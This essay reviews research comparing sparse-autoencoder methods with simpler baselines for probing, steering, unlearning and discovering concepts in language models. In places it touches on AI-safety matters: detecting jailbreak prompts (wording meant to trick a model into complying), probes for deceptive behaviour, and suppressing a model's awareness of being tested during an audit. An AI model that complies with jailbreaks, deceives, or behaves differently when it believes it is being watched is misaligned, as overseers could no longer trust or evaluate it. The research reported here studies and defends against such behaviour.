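Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and widened the test to 113 datasets. Their new procedure, which they called a "quiver of arrows", compares two imaginary practitioners. The first has five baseline classifiers and uses whichever does best on held-out validation data. The second chooses the same way from those five plus SAE probes. The difference between their scores on fresh test data measures how much SAEs add for someone who already has the baselines.

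With 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues had partly expected this, because an SAE has little to add when a probe has plenty of training data. They then cut the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Under these conditions, the second practitioner chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets but still gained nothing on average.

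Flipped labels would also corrupt the validation data, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested label noise by comparing an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe's earlier advantage disappeared. They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions, such as translated text or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these versions.

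Stronger baselines explain only part of the reversal. The baseline in the label-noise test was logistic regression both times, so something else must have changed the result. The paper used a much smaller SAE and nearly twice as many datasets, and either difference might be responsible.

The clearest example of a baseline changing the result involves long prompts. The paper's main tests used only the activations at the last token. Anthropic had instead taken each latent's maximum activation across the prompt, which makes sense because a high value at any token suggests that the latent's concept came up. Anthropic had also done this with the raw activations, where it makes much less sense. The individual numbers in an activation vector don't usually mean anything alone, and taking the maximum of each produces a vector that may match no token in the prompt.

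Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer opponent, which learns where in the prompt to look:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The direction $\mathbf{v}$ is used to detect the concept, as in an ordinary probe, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines each token's weight $a_t$. Both are learned during training. The multi-token comparisons below used 60 of the datasets.

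| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better in validation | Last token or learned weighting, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

Depending on the row, SAE probes look almost useless, promising for a fifth of tasks, or occasionally useful. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which multi-token SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related data, but those baselines, too, used a single token.

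A rule in 2023 or 2024 that required a baseline but let researchers choose it would probably have let SAEs through. SAEs had beaten neurons and principal components, and they had roughly matched or beaten pooled raw activations on Anthropic's synthetic data. They failed only when researchers searched hard for strong baselines. Kantamneni and Engels wrote afterwards that they had repeatedly been fooled by promising SAE results until they did this, and that they had really wanted SAEs to win. Researchers who only have to satisfy a rule have much less reason to search that hard.

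The same thing happened to their results on faulty datasets. A latent that was good at separating ChatGPT's text from human text responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. Another latent picked out ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset, and often disagreed with the official labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could reveal both flaws. Across millions of tokens of ordinary text, the classifier for ChatGPT text was most active on punctuation, and the sentences on which the CoLA classifier disagreed with the labels were mostly mislabelled.

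One SAE result on CoLA held up. On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether SAEs were getting better at this. They tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on the same small model, using 16 latents per probe. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Over the same period, as Kantamneni and Engels point out in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, new designs had improved on the measure researchers were using, reconstruction loss at a given level of sparsity. The original 2023 design was only a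 little behind the rest, which supports the guess that SAEs would also have done badly in an early comparison with good probes. A sudden improvement later is still possible, but the trend would have been a weak argument for giving SAEs more time.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs had a decent chance of outperforming other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into complying).

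The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Jailbreaks were added to some harmful prompts to make the task harder. Some harmful text was also turned into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The test for unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data used other sources, two jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training, and new innocent requests such as repeating the text in capitals. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

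An ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation vector, scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. SAE probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set. Those that used about 20 latents classified the familiar data nearly perfectly but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

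The team suspected that the SAEs' training was part of the problem. Google DeepMind had trained its public SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe, which still performed better. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch did no better than fine-tuning. A strict rule applied to the first result would have counted the whole gap against the method, even though about half of it came from a fault the team could fix.

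The task also turned out to be much easier for linear probes than the team had expected. The baseline's AUC was 0.999, so a requirement to beat it would have been nearly impossible to meet, and nobody knew that before running the test. The test could still show that SAEs were worse, and it did. Smith and colleagues had set themselves a more forgiving standard, because they would have considered an SAE promising if it came close to the baseline while working in a noticeably different way.

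They also mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried both kinds of probe on deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes worked better there too.

### Why the SAE probe starts behind, and why it might have caught up

An SAE computes its latents from the activations and its reconstruction from the latents. Neither step can add information about the concept. For a label $y$, such as "harmful",

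$$I(y;\hat{\mathbf{x}}) \le I(y;f(\mathbf{x})) \le I(y;\mathbf{x})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the SAE drops something relevant to harmfulness, no classifier that reads only the SAE's output can get it back. The best possible classifier on the raw activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible one on the latents.

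Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on the SAE reconstructions and comparing them with probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction probes' AUC was lower by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the gap on unfamiliar data was 0.039. A test on familiar data alone would therefore have missed most of the drop in performance.

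The inequality doesn't settle whether an SAE can help a probe, because real probes are not the best possible classifiers. A linear probe can only draw one straight boundary, and an SAE's ReLU, though it adds no information, can make that boundary easier to draw. Suppose a concept is present whenever a single activation $x$ is above 1 or below −1. No linear probe on $x$ can detect the concept, since it has only one cut-off. But a linear probe on the SAE latents $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x-1)$ can, because their sum is positive exactly when the concept is present.

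The researchers mainly hoped that a sparse probe would be too limited to learn the wrong thing. Gemma 2 9B has roughly 3,500 activations per token at each layer, so a full linear probe has nearly as many weights as Smith and colleagues had training examples, and it can pick up many accidental patterns. A probe on 20 latents has 20 weights, and if each latent represents a real concept, the probe has to build its answer from those few concepts.

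Smith and colleagues divide what a probe might learn into three categories: noise, which appears only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere; and the true signal. With thousands of examples, both kinds of probe learned to ignore the noise, but the linear probes were better at distinguishing the true signal from spurious correlations.

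They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE learned those concepts badly or lacks some of them. Spurious correlations can also have their own latents, as clean as those for the true signal, in which case using only a few latents doesn't protect against them.

Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure to a single latent, which detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. Its label was accurate for English text, but the latent had matched an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Such a latent could easily have received full marks on the 2023 tests of description.

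They also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. For three tasks, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but all eight seemed necessary in the third. The probes had lost much more than this when the data changed, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

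The choice of layer may have favoured the baselines a little. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 20 of the model because the baselines did best there. An SAE might have had a cleaner latent for some concepts at another layer, and a bad layer hurts a probe restricted to a few latents more than one that can combine thousands of weak signals. This seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

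### What a lost probing test counts against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought Smith and colleagues had drawn the wrong lesson. In an exchange on X that he later copied under their post, he argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false even with a perfect SAE, one that broke activations into understandable concepts and left nothing out, so sparse probes might still generalise no better than ordinary ones. He was glad of the result but thought it counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

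Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that the probing test was only one of his reasons. Other practical tests had also failed, SAEs had shown several technical faults, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. But he defended the test, arguing that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful for things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad at finding it.

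Marks's point about the perfect SAE is hard to answer, and Smith and colleagues had largely conceded it when they wrote that they were now much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If a perfect SAE can fail this test, failing it is weak evidence about an SAE's quality. Nanda's reply works because it is about practical usefulness instead. Someone who wants to catch harmful requests doesn't care whether the SAE represents the model faithfully, and the linear probe is better for that purpose.

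Nanda agreed that his team could have chosen better tasks. Marks would have let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by deleting those that looked irrelevant before training the probe. The experiment with o1's rankings was a small test of this idea, with a language model judging the latents instead of people, and it helped a little.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where people know which concept they want but cannot collect examples that isolate it. His example was a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Gender and profession always went together in the training data, so there were no labels for training a separate gender probe. Marks and his colleagues looked through the latents, removed those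 that seemed to be about gender, and got a fairer classifier.

That would be a known concept that a linear probe cannot handle, and so a fairer test for an SAE advantage than any of those above. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which weakened the example. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and said he was less confident the method would work on harder ones, though he still believed the argument behind it. A commenter replying to him doubted that the situation would come up much in practice, since people could put a lot of effort into collecting better data instead.

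Marks concluded from cases like this that when a simple method matches an SAE, the SAE's success is less impressive, and fewer tasks need interpretability than people thought. On his account, a baseline requirement in 2023 would have helped researchers choose which problems to work on, even if it gave them little evidence about whether SAEs decompose a model well.

### Personal data and a protein model

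The best-known counterexample comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes trained on synthetic messages generalized to real ones much better than other probes did. Smith and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of advantage on unfamiliar data but did not.

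Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost between 15 and 500 times less than having a language model judge each message, with comparable accuracy. That saving is not a reason to prefer SAEs over linear probes on raw activations, which are also very cheap. Only the result on real messages shows a difference between the two kinds of probe, and it comes from one task and from a company that sells this sort of tool.

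Goodfire's staff have been more guarded elsewhere. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, list detecting personal information, hallucinations and harmful intent as tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifiers also learned from synthetic prompts, and those using raw activations did slightly better on human data. So moving from synthetic to real text does not reliably favour SAEs, and the Rakuten result may depend on the particular task, languages or SAE.

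*SAEBER*, which appeared by May 2026, describes a smaller test on RFDiffusion3, a protein-design model rather than a language model. The probes had to separate dangerous designs from harmless ones, with only 275 protein sequences for training and testing. The best SAE probe had an AUC of 0.817, 0.054 higher than the matching probe on raw activations.

The reported uncertainty on the SAE score is ±0.10, nearly twice that lead. If both probes used the same data splits, the lead could be less uncertain than either score, but 275 sequences are too few to confirm it. Kantamneni and Engels also first saw an advantage for SAEs when data was scarce, but it disappeared when they tested more datasets.

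## Steering compared with prompting, and repeat tests that changed the ranking

The probing results don't show how well SAEs steer, because a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily change what a model writes when added to its activations. Steering also has a more obvious alternative in prompting, since anyone who wants a chatbot to bring up baseball can ask it to.

### What the first steering papers compared

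In *Activation Addition* (2023), the first version of their steering paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a model that continues text and was not trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, they had it continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times while they added a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% for the unmodified model. The vector hardly changed the model's performance on almost 30,000 general-knowledge sentences.

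These results compared steering with the unmodified model, so they don't show whether starting the prompt with a sentence about weddings would have worked as well. The October 2024 revision compared steering with other methods, both in its toxicity test and in a test of how often each method could make OPT follow a positive opening with negative text, or the reverse. Steering succeeded 43% of the time from positive to negative and 56% in the other direction, compared with 31% and 37% for prompting. PREADD, a technique from July 2023 that adjusts the model's next-token probabilities, scored 63% and 62%. On this test, steering would have met a requirement to beat prompting but not one to beat PREADD.

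Even steering's win over prompting is doubtful, because Turner and colleagues took some of the rival methods' numbers from earlier work that had sampled text with different settings. The prompted model turned negative openings positive less often than the unmodified model did (37% against 45%). I doubt the prompt made the model worse at this; the different settings are a likelier cause.

Those numbers are therefore weak evidence that steering would have won in 2023.

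Other early work used more data. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) needed labelled question-and-answer pairs to find directions associated with true answers, then shifted the activations along them. On Llama 2, a chat model that follows instructions, adding a vector for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) reportedly changed the answers more than prompting with examples or supervised retraining did.

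In their summer 2023 comparison, the MATS group used pairs of sentences, one describing something more pleasant than the other, to extract a direction for pleasantness from Llama 2 7B in six ways. They tested each direction, along with random ones, at classifying sentences, steering the model and removing the concept from its activations (*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*).

Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%, but in later layers it steered noticeably worse than the other methods. The group suspected it had learned correlations that helped with classification but had little effect on what the model wrote. The love-minus-hate vector, which needs no training data, classified about 78% of the pairs correctly. Difference-in-means steered well and was one of only two methods, out of six, that worked for removal. The group did not test prompting.

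The participant who recalled this work under the post by Smith and colleagues added that the results had reached a formal paper only as a single figure in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which covered much broader work on honesty, power-seeking and other safety topics. In hindsight, the participant thought the comparison might have deserved its own paper. More than a year before AxBench, the field therefore had a good steering baseline that took little compute. A rule that researchers must report baselines would not have helped much here, because somebody had already run and published the comparison, but it had received little attention.

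### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and retraining on 500 concepts. In AxBench, a language model judges each steered answer on whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it does what the user asked ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the total is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

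If the concept is baseball and the user asks for a soup recipe, a fluent answer that works baseball in well but gives only half the recipe gets $C = 2$, $I = 1$ and $F = 2$, for a total of $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If any of the three scores is 0, the total is 0, so a model that just repeats "baseball" scores 0.

These are the average scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents at two layers, so prompting has two scores even though it doesn't act on a layer.

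| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering method by Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The lowest total above zero is 1, for an answer that scores 1 on everything. The SAE-steered answers averaged 0.191, so at least 81% of them scored zero on at least one of concept, instruction and fluency. The highest possible total is 2, so the prompted answers' average means that at least 54% of them scored above zero.

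Every concept in the test was the label of one of the SAE's own latents, which seemed to favour the SAE. But these labels were generated automatically and can be wrong, and Wu and colleagues partly blame them for the SAE's low scores. Using labelled examples to choose the latents should have fixed that problem, but it didn't improve the scores at all.

### Better latents or an easier test

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Some latents, which they call input features, respond to particular words in the input but have little effect on the output. Others, which they call output features, promote particular words in the output, whatever they respond to in the input. One latent in Gemma 2 is most active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school". Another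 latent had little to do with the word "hair" in the input, but turning it up produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. People usually chose latents by the text that activates them, which tends to find input features.

Their remedy is an output score. First they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction should promote, by applying the model's last processing step to the direction itself. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly and look at whichever listed token ranks highest. If it has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

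$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent turned up minus $P$ without it. It was 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent. The calculation takes about one run of the model per latent and requires no labelled data.

On AxBench, keeping only latents with high output scores greatly raised the average. Arad and colleagues also ran the test without the filter, so readers can separate the filter's effect from the effect of rerunning the test.

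| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter accounts for about 70% of the 0.355 total rise in score at layer 20, but only about 25% of the rise at layer 31. Repeating the test alone nearly tripled the layer 31 score, from 0.140 to 0.387, close to the 0.401 that Wu and colleagues published for ReFT-r1. Arad and colleagues suggest two causes. They had to draw a new sample of user instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs, and the language-model judge may be unstable.

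Whatever the cause, the new SAE scores and the old baseline scores come from different runs. Arad and colleagues conclude that SAEs beat every other method of steering through activations at layer 31 and reach about 91% of LoRA's score at layer 20. If the new instructions were easier, though, LoRA and ReFT-r1 would probably have scored higher on them too.

The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while prompting was tested on all 500 concepts. In a separate test on latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them, and the best AxBench scores used a threshold ten times higher. A high average over the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who needs to steer toward a concept whose latent has a low output score.

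Five months later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tried the filter on SAEs they had trained themselves. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score from 0.142 to 0.255. Their own method, which selects the latents that most change the model's confidence in its next token, reached 0.289. So filtering does help, but the unfiltered score was low again, and even the best result was below the 0.322 that Wu and colleagues published for difference-in-means. This comparison is rough because the concepts were different, and it slightly favors SAEs because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best.

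They also tested an assumption behind much of the early work, that latents people can understand are good for steering. When pairs of SAEs from a set of 90 were compared, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The tests that SAEs passed in 2023 measured interpretability, so passing them was only weak evidence that SAEs would steer well.

### Steering with the help of labels

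Jørgensen and Hansen got SAEs closest to the trained methods by changing the source of the labels to the topic tags that users put on questions in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent and each tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted which posts had the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. A latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, was labeled "baseball".

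They ran the AxBench test on these pairs, and on several forums the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original paper. They had developed the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked on layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. 100 random latents with the usual automatic labels scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had found, which makes it less likely that an easier test explains the improvement.

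Some of the SAEs' improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting, which stayed ahead of the SAEs, also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, possibly because a simple label such as "baseball" is clearer to the model than a long automatic description. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts, so the near-tie is between SAEs on concepts with good latents and LoRA on the original 500. They also tried 20 steering strengths for each latent and chose one, which is reasonable but takes more work than writing a prompt.

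The use of labels is a bigger problem for the original case for SAEs, which was partly that they found directions without labelled data. Someone with a thousand posts tagged "baseball" can make a difference-in-means vector from them within minutes, without an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their latents with vectors made from the same tags. Unless the latents steer better than those vectors, using labels to improve SAE steering removes the reason to prefer it.

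Part of the advantage remains, because the tags only name a direction the SAE had already found. A single SAE can therefore serve thousands of tags, and the direction doesn't depend on quirks of the tagged posts. Steering can then test the name. If turning up the "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right and not an accident of one dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen see more use for this in research than in products, and they describe steering as controlled damage to the model. The filter based on output scores needs no labels, so it keeps the original advantage, although somebody still has to work out which latent matches the concept they want.

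*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It used the same pairs of positive and negative examples for a difference-in-means vector and four SAE methods. The SAE methods pick out latents that behave differently on the two kinds of example and add up their directions. Liu and colleagues also included similar latents that the usual ranking had missed. The result is roughly a difference-in-means vector without the parts that the SAE methods exclude as irrelevant.

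| Success rate (%) | Unmodified model | Difference-in-means | Four SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 59.5–60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

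The SAE methods won five of the six comparisons and narrowly lost the other. (Knowledge conflicts are cases where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.) So an SAE can help even when labels are available, which is more than the original AxBench results suggested. But this isn't the benefit people hoped for in 2023, because Liu and colleagues tried 100 to 1,500 latents at a time, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. Their results also don't include prompting.

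### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous biology, while leaving the rest intact, had a similar result. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) forced biology-related latents to negative values whenever they became active. The model lost some of the knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an existing method that retrains the model. Smith and colleagues listed this among the negative results that persuaded them to move away from SAEs.

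In 2025, Muhamed and colleagues restricted the intervention to prompts that the latents flagged as being about the forbidden subject, which spared most harmless prompts. They reported better results than leading unlearning methods. Needing examples of the forbidden subject gave SAEs no special advantage here, because the rival methods needed them too. However, a system that detects the subject before intervening has an obvious new baseline, a linear probe that triggers a refusal, and SAEs had trouble beating probes at detection.

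The failed test was still useful because other researchers turned the set-up from Farrell and colleagues into a standard task in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, so later methods had something to improve on.

### A method or one version of it

The version of SAE steering that lost on AxBench used a single latent at a time from one public collection, Gemma Scope, chosen by an automatic label or by how well it detected the concept. Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs from the same collection and got much better results without training anything new. The better directions had been available since 2024, but people had been choosing the wrong ones. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole procedure for most forums in under a day on one machine. A team that had stopped after the 0.191 result would have missed an improvement that took very little computing.

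Smith and colleagues had warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The repeat tests suggest that changing the details and seeing which results hold can partly solve this problem. The gap between SAEs and LoRA shrank a lot once researchers chose latents differently. The gap with prompting shrank too, but prompting still came out ahead in every repeat that included it. As of mid-2026, AxBench had correctly rejected SAE steering as a replacement for prompting but had underestimated how well SAEs could steer.

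Whether prompting is a fair baseline depends on what someone wants from steering. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers trained the model precisely to follow instructions. But prompting is the right baseline for a company that wants its chatbot to mention a product, because the company can make use of that training. On the concept score alone, Jørgensen and Hansen's latents scored nearly as well as prompting, which suggests that most of the remaining gap came from less fluent answers or from neglecting the user's request.

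The prompting score doesn't show whether a direction really represents baseball, because a model can follow an instruction about baseball whether or not anyone has found the right direction. Random directions and other methods of finding directions are better baselines for testing that claim, and the MATS group was already using both in 2023.

Prompts also work poorly for some jobs. Telling a model to ignore the possibility that it is being tested may make it think about tests, which is one reason to suppress the idea in its activations instead, as Anthropic's researchers did when auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5. In AxBench, a model has to work a named concept into its answer, which is about the easiest thing to request in words. Requiring steering to beat prompting on that task would have stopped steering research without testing it on the jobs where instructions are least reliable.

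## Tests of discovering concepts nobody had specified

Peng and colleagues think SAEs were defeated in 2025 because detection, steering and unlearning all start with a known concept. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball, or a filter to catch harmful requests, already has the concept in mind. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concept, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. The concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that headlines expressing it get more clicks.

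An SAE seems suited to such questions because it turns an endless range of possible concepts into a list that a computer can search. Its mistakes also do less harm, because once a latent has led a researcher to consider "surprise", the researcher can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of the headlines that express surprise would be a poor detector, but it could still lead the researcher to the right idea.

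### How well the distinction fits

Discovery was a goal for SAEs before the losses. This matters because Peng and colleagues drew their distinction afterwards, to explain those losses, and a distinction drawn afterwards can easily be made to put all the successes on one side. In the exchange that Marks copied, the Google DeepMind side recalled that finding "unknown unknowns" had been one of the original hopes for SAEs, along with representing concepts crisply and breaking activations down completely. The team's tests had addressed only the other two hopes. The main discovery experiment also came out in February 2025, within weeks of the large negative comparisons, too soon for anyone to have designed it as a reply.

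Some results don't fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. SAEs did well with known concepts in Goodfire's work on personal data and in most of the steering comparisons by Liu and colleagues. Peng and colleagues mention other such successes and don't rule out more. Conversely, Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could expose the same two dataset flaws that SAEs had, even though nobody had named those flaws beforehand.

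One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues describe also lacks a baseline. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggests that it plans the rhyme ahead. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed this. Few people would have known to look for those latents, but without a comparison, the result doesn't show that an SAE finds such things better than a simpler method would.

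### Hypotheses from headlines and speeches

The same five researchers had already run a discovery task that included competing methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) used three collections of text: news headlines with their level of engagement, speeches in Congress with the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews with their ratings. The task was to find what in the text predicts the engagement, party or rating.

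Their method first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains an SAE on the embeddings. Next, a regression selects a small set of latents that predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that activate each selected latent with texts that don't, and describes the difference. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more engagement, or that headlines with a question for the reader get less.

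A latent can predict the outcome well and still get a bad description, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much a bad description can cost. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and scale the outcome $Y$ to lie between 0 and 1. The predictive power of the latent is the difference in average outcome between texts that activate it and texts that don't:

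$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

The predictive power of the description, $S(\hat{Z})$, cannot differ from this by more than

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active. Suppose a latent has $S(Z) = 0.30$, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.95, and 95% of texts neither activate the latent nor fit the description. Then $\delta$ is about 0.105, so the description must have a predictive power of at least 0.195. If precision falls to 0.70, $\delta$ rises to 0.316 and the guarantee is worthless. The method therefore needs latents that people can describe accurately, and SAEs had been good at producing these since 2023.

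Of the 60 hypotheses the SAE method produced, 45 were statistically significant. None of the three baselines produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. The baselines included topic modelling, which groups texts by their vocabulary or embeddings, and prompting a language model with examples from both sides. Picking features straight from the embeddings, without an SAE, also did worse. The SAE method used at most a tenth as much computing as recent methods based on language models. On synthetic data with known answers, its lead was smaller, at least 0.06 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

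A lead of 45 to 24 is large, but not every significant hypothesis is a discovery. For example, one of the 45 or so was presumably that people who plan to return to a restaurant rate it highly. But Movva and colleagues also report hypotheses about headlines and speeches that earlier detailed analyses had missed. These results don't depend on whether the SAE explains how a language model works, because the researchers used it to study the texts.

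Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) gave the method a harder test in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They built pairs of collections from summaries of bills in Congress, so that they knew the differences in advance. For instance, the health bills in one collection might all be about mental health, and those in the other about the drug industry. Each pair differed in three social policy topics and three government or economic ones, and a method had three guesses to find the social policy differences. A language model gave each guess 1 point if it matched the true difference, half a point if it was related and nothing otherwise.

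The table includes two reference points. For the random one, a language model described the difference between two arbitrary groups of texts. For the oracle, the model received 20 texts from the correct sides of each difference.

| Share of social policy bills in the first collection | Random | Better of two prompts | Standard SAE method | Adjusted SAE method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.280 | 0.330 | 0.557 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
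| 35% | 0.400 | 0.137 | 0.383 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| 20% | 0.347 | 0.067 | 0.393 | 0.730 | 0.723 |

The standard SAE method beat prompting in every row, but in the lower two rows it did about as well as random guessing. Its guesses probably described larger differences in the other topics, which were real but earned no points. Prompting may have scored low for the same reason. On a second measure, based on whether the guesses pick out the right texts, one of the prompts scored slightly higher than the standard SAE method in the easiest version, at 0.410 against 0.394.

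Xu and colleagues fixed the SAE method by subtracting each topic's average from the latents and the outcome, then giving rare topics more weight. This was easy because the SAE's latents are fixed before selection starts, so ordinary statistical corrections work on them. Telling the language model each text's topic was not an adequate substitute for these corrections.

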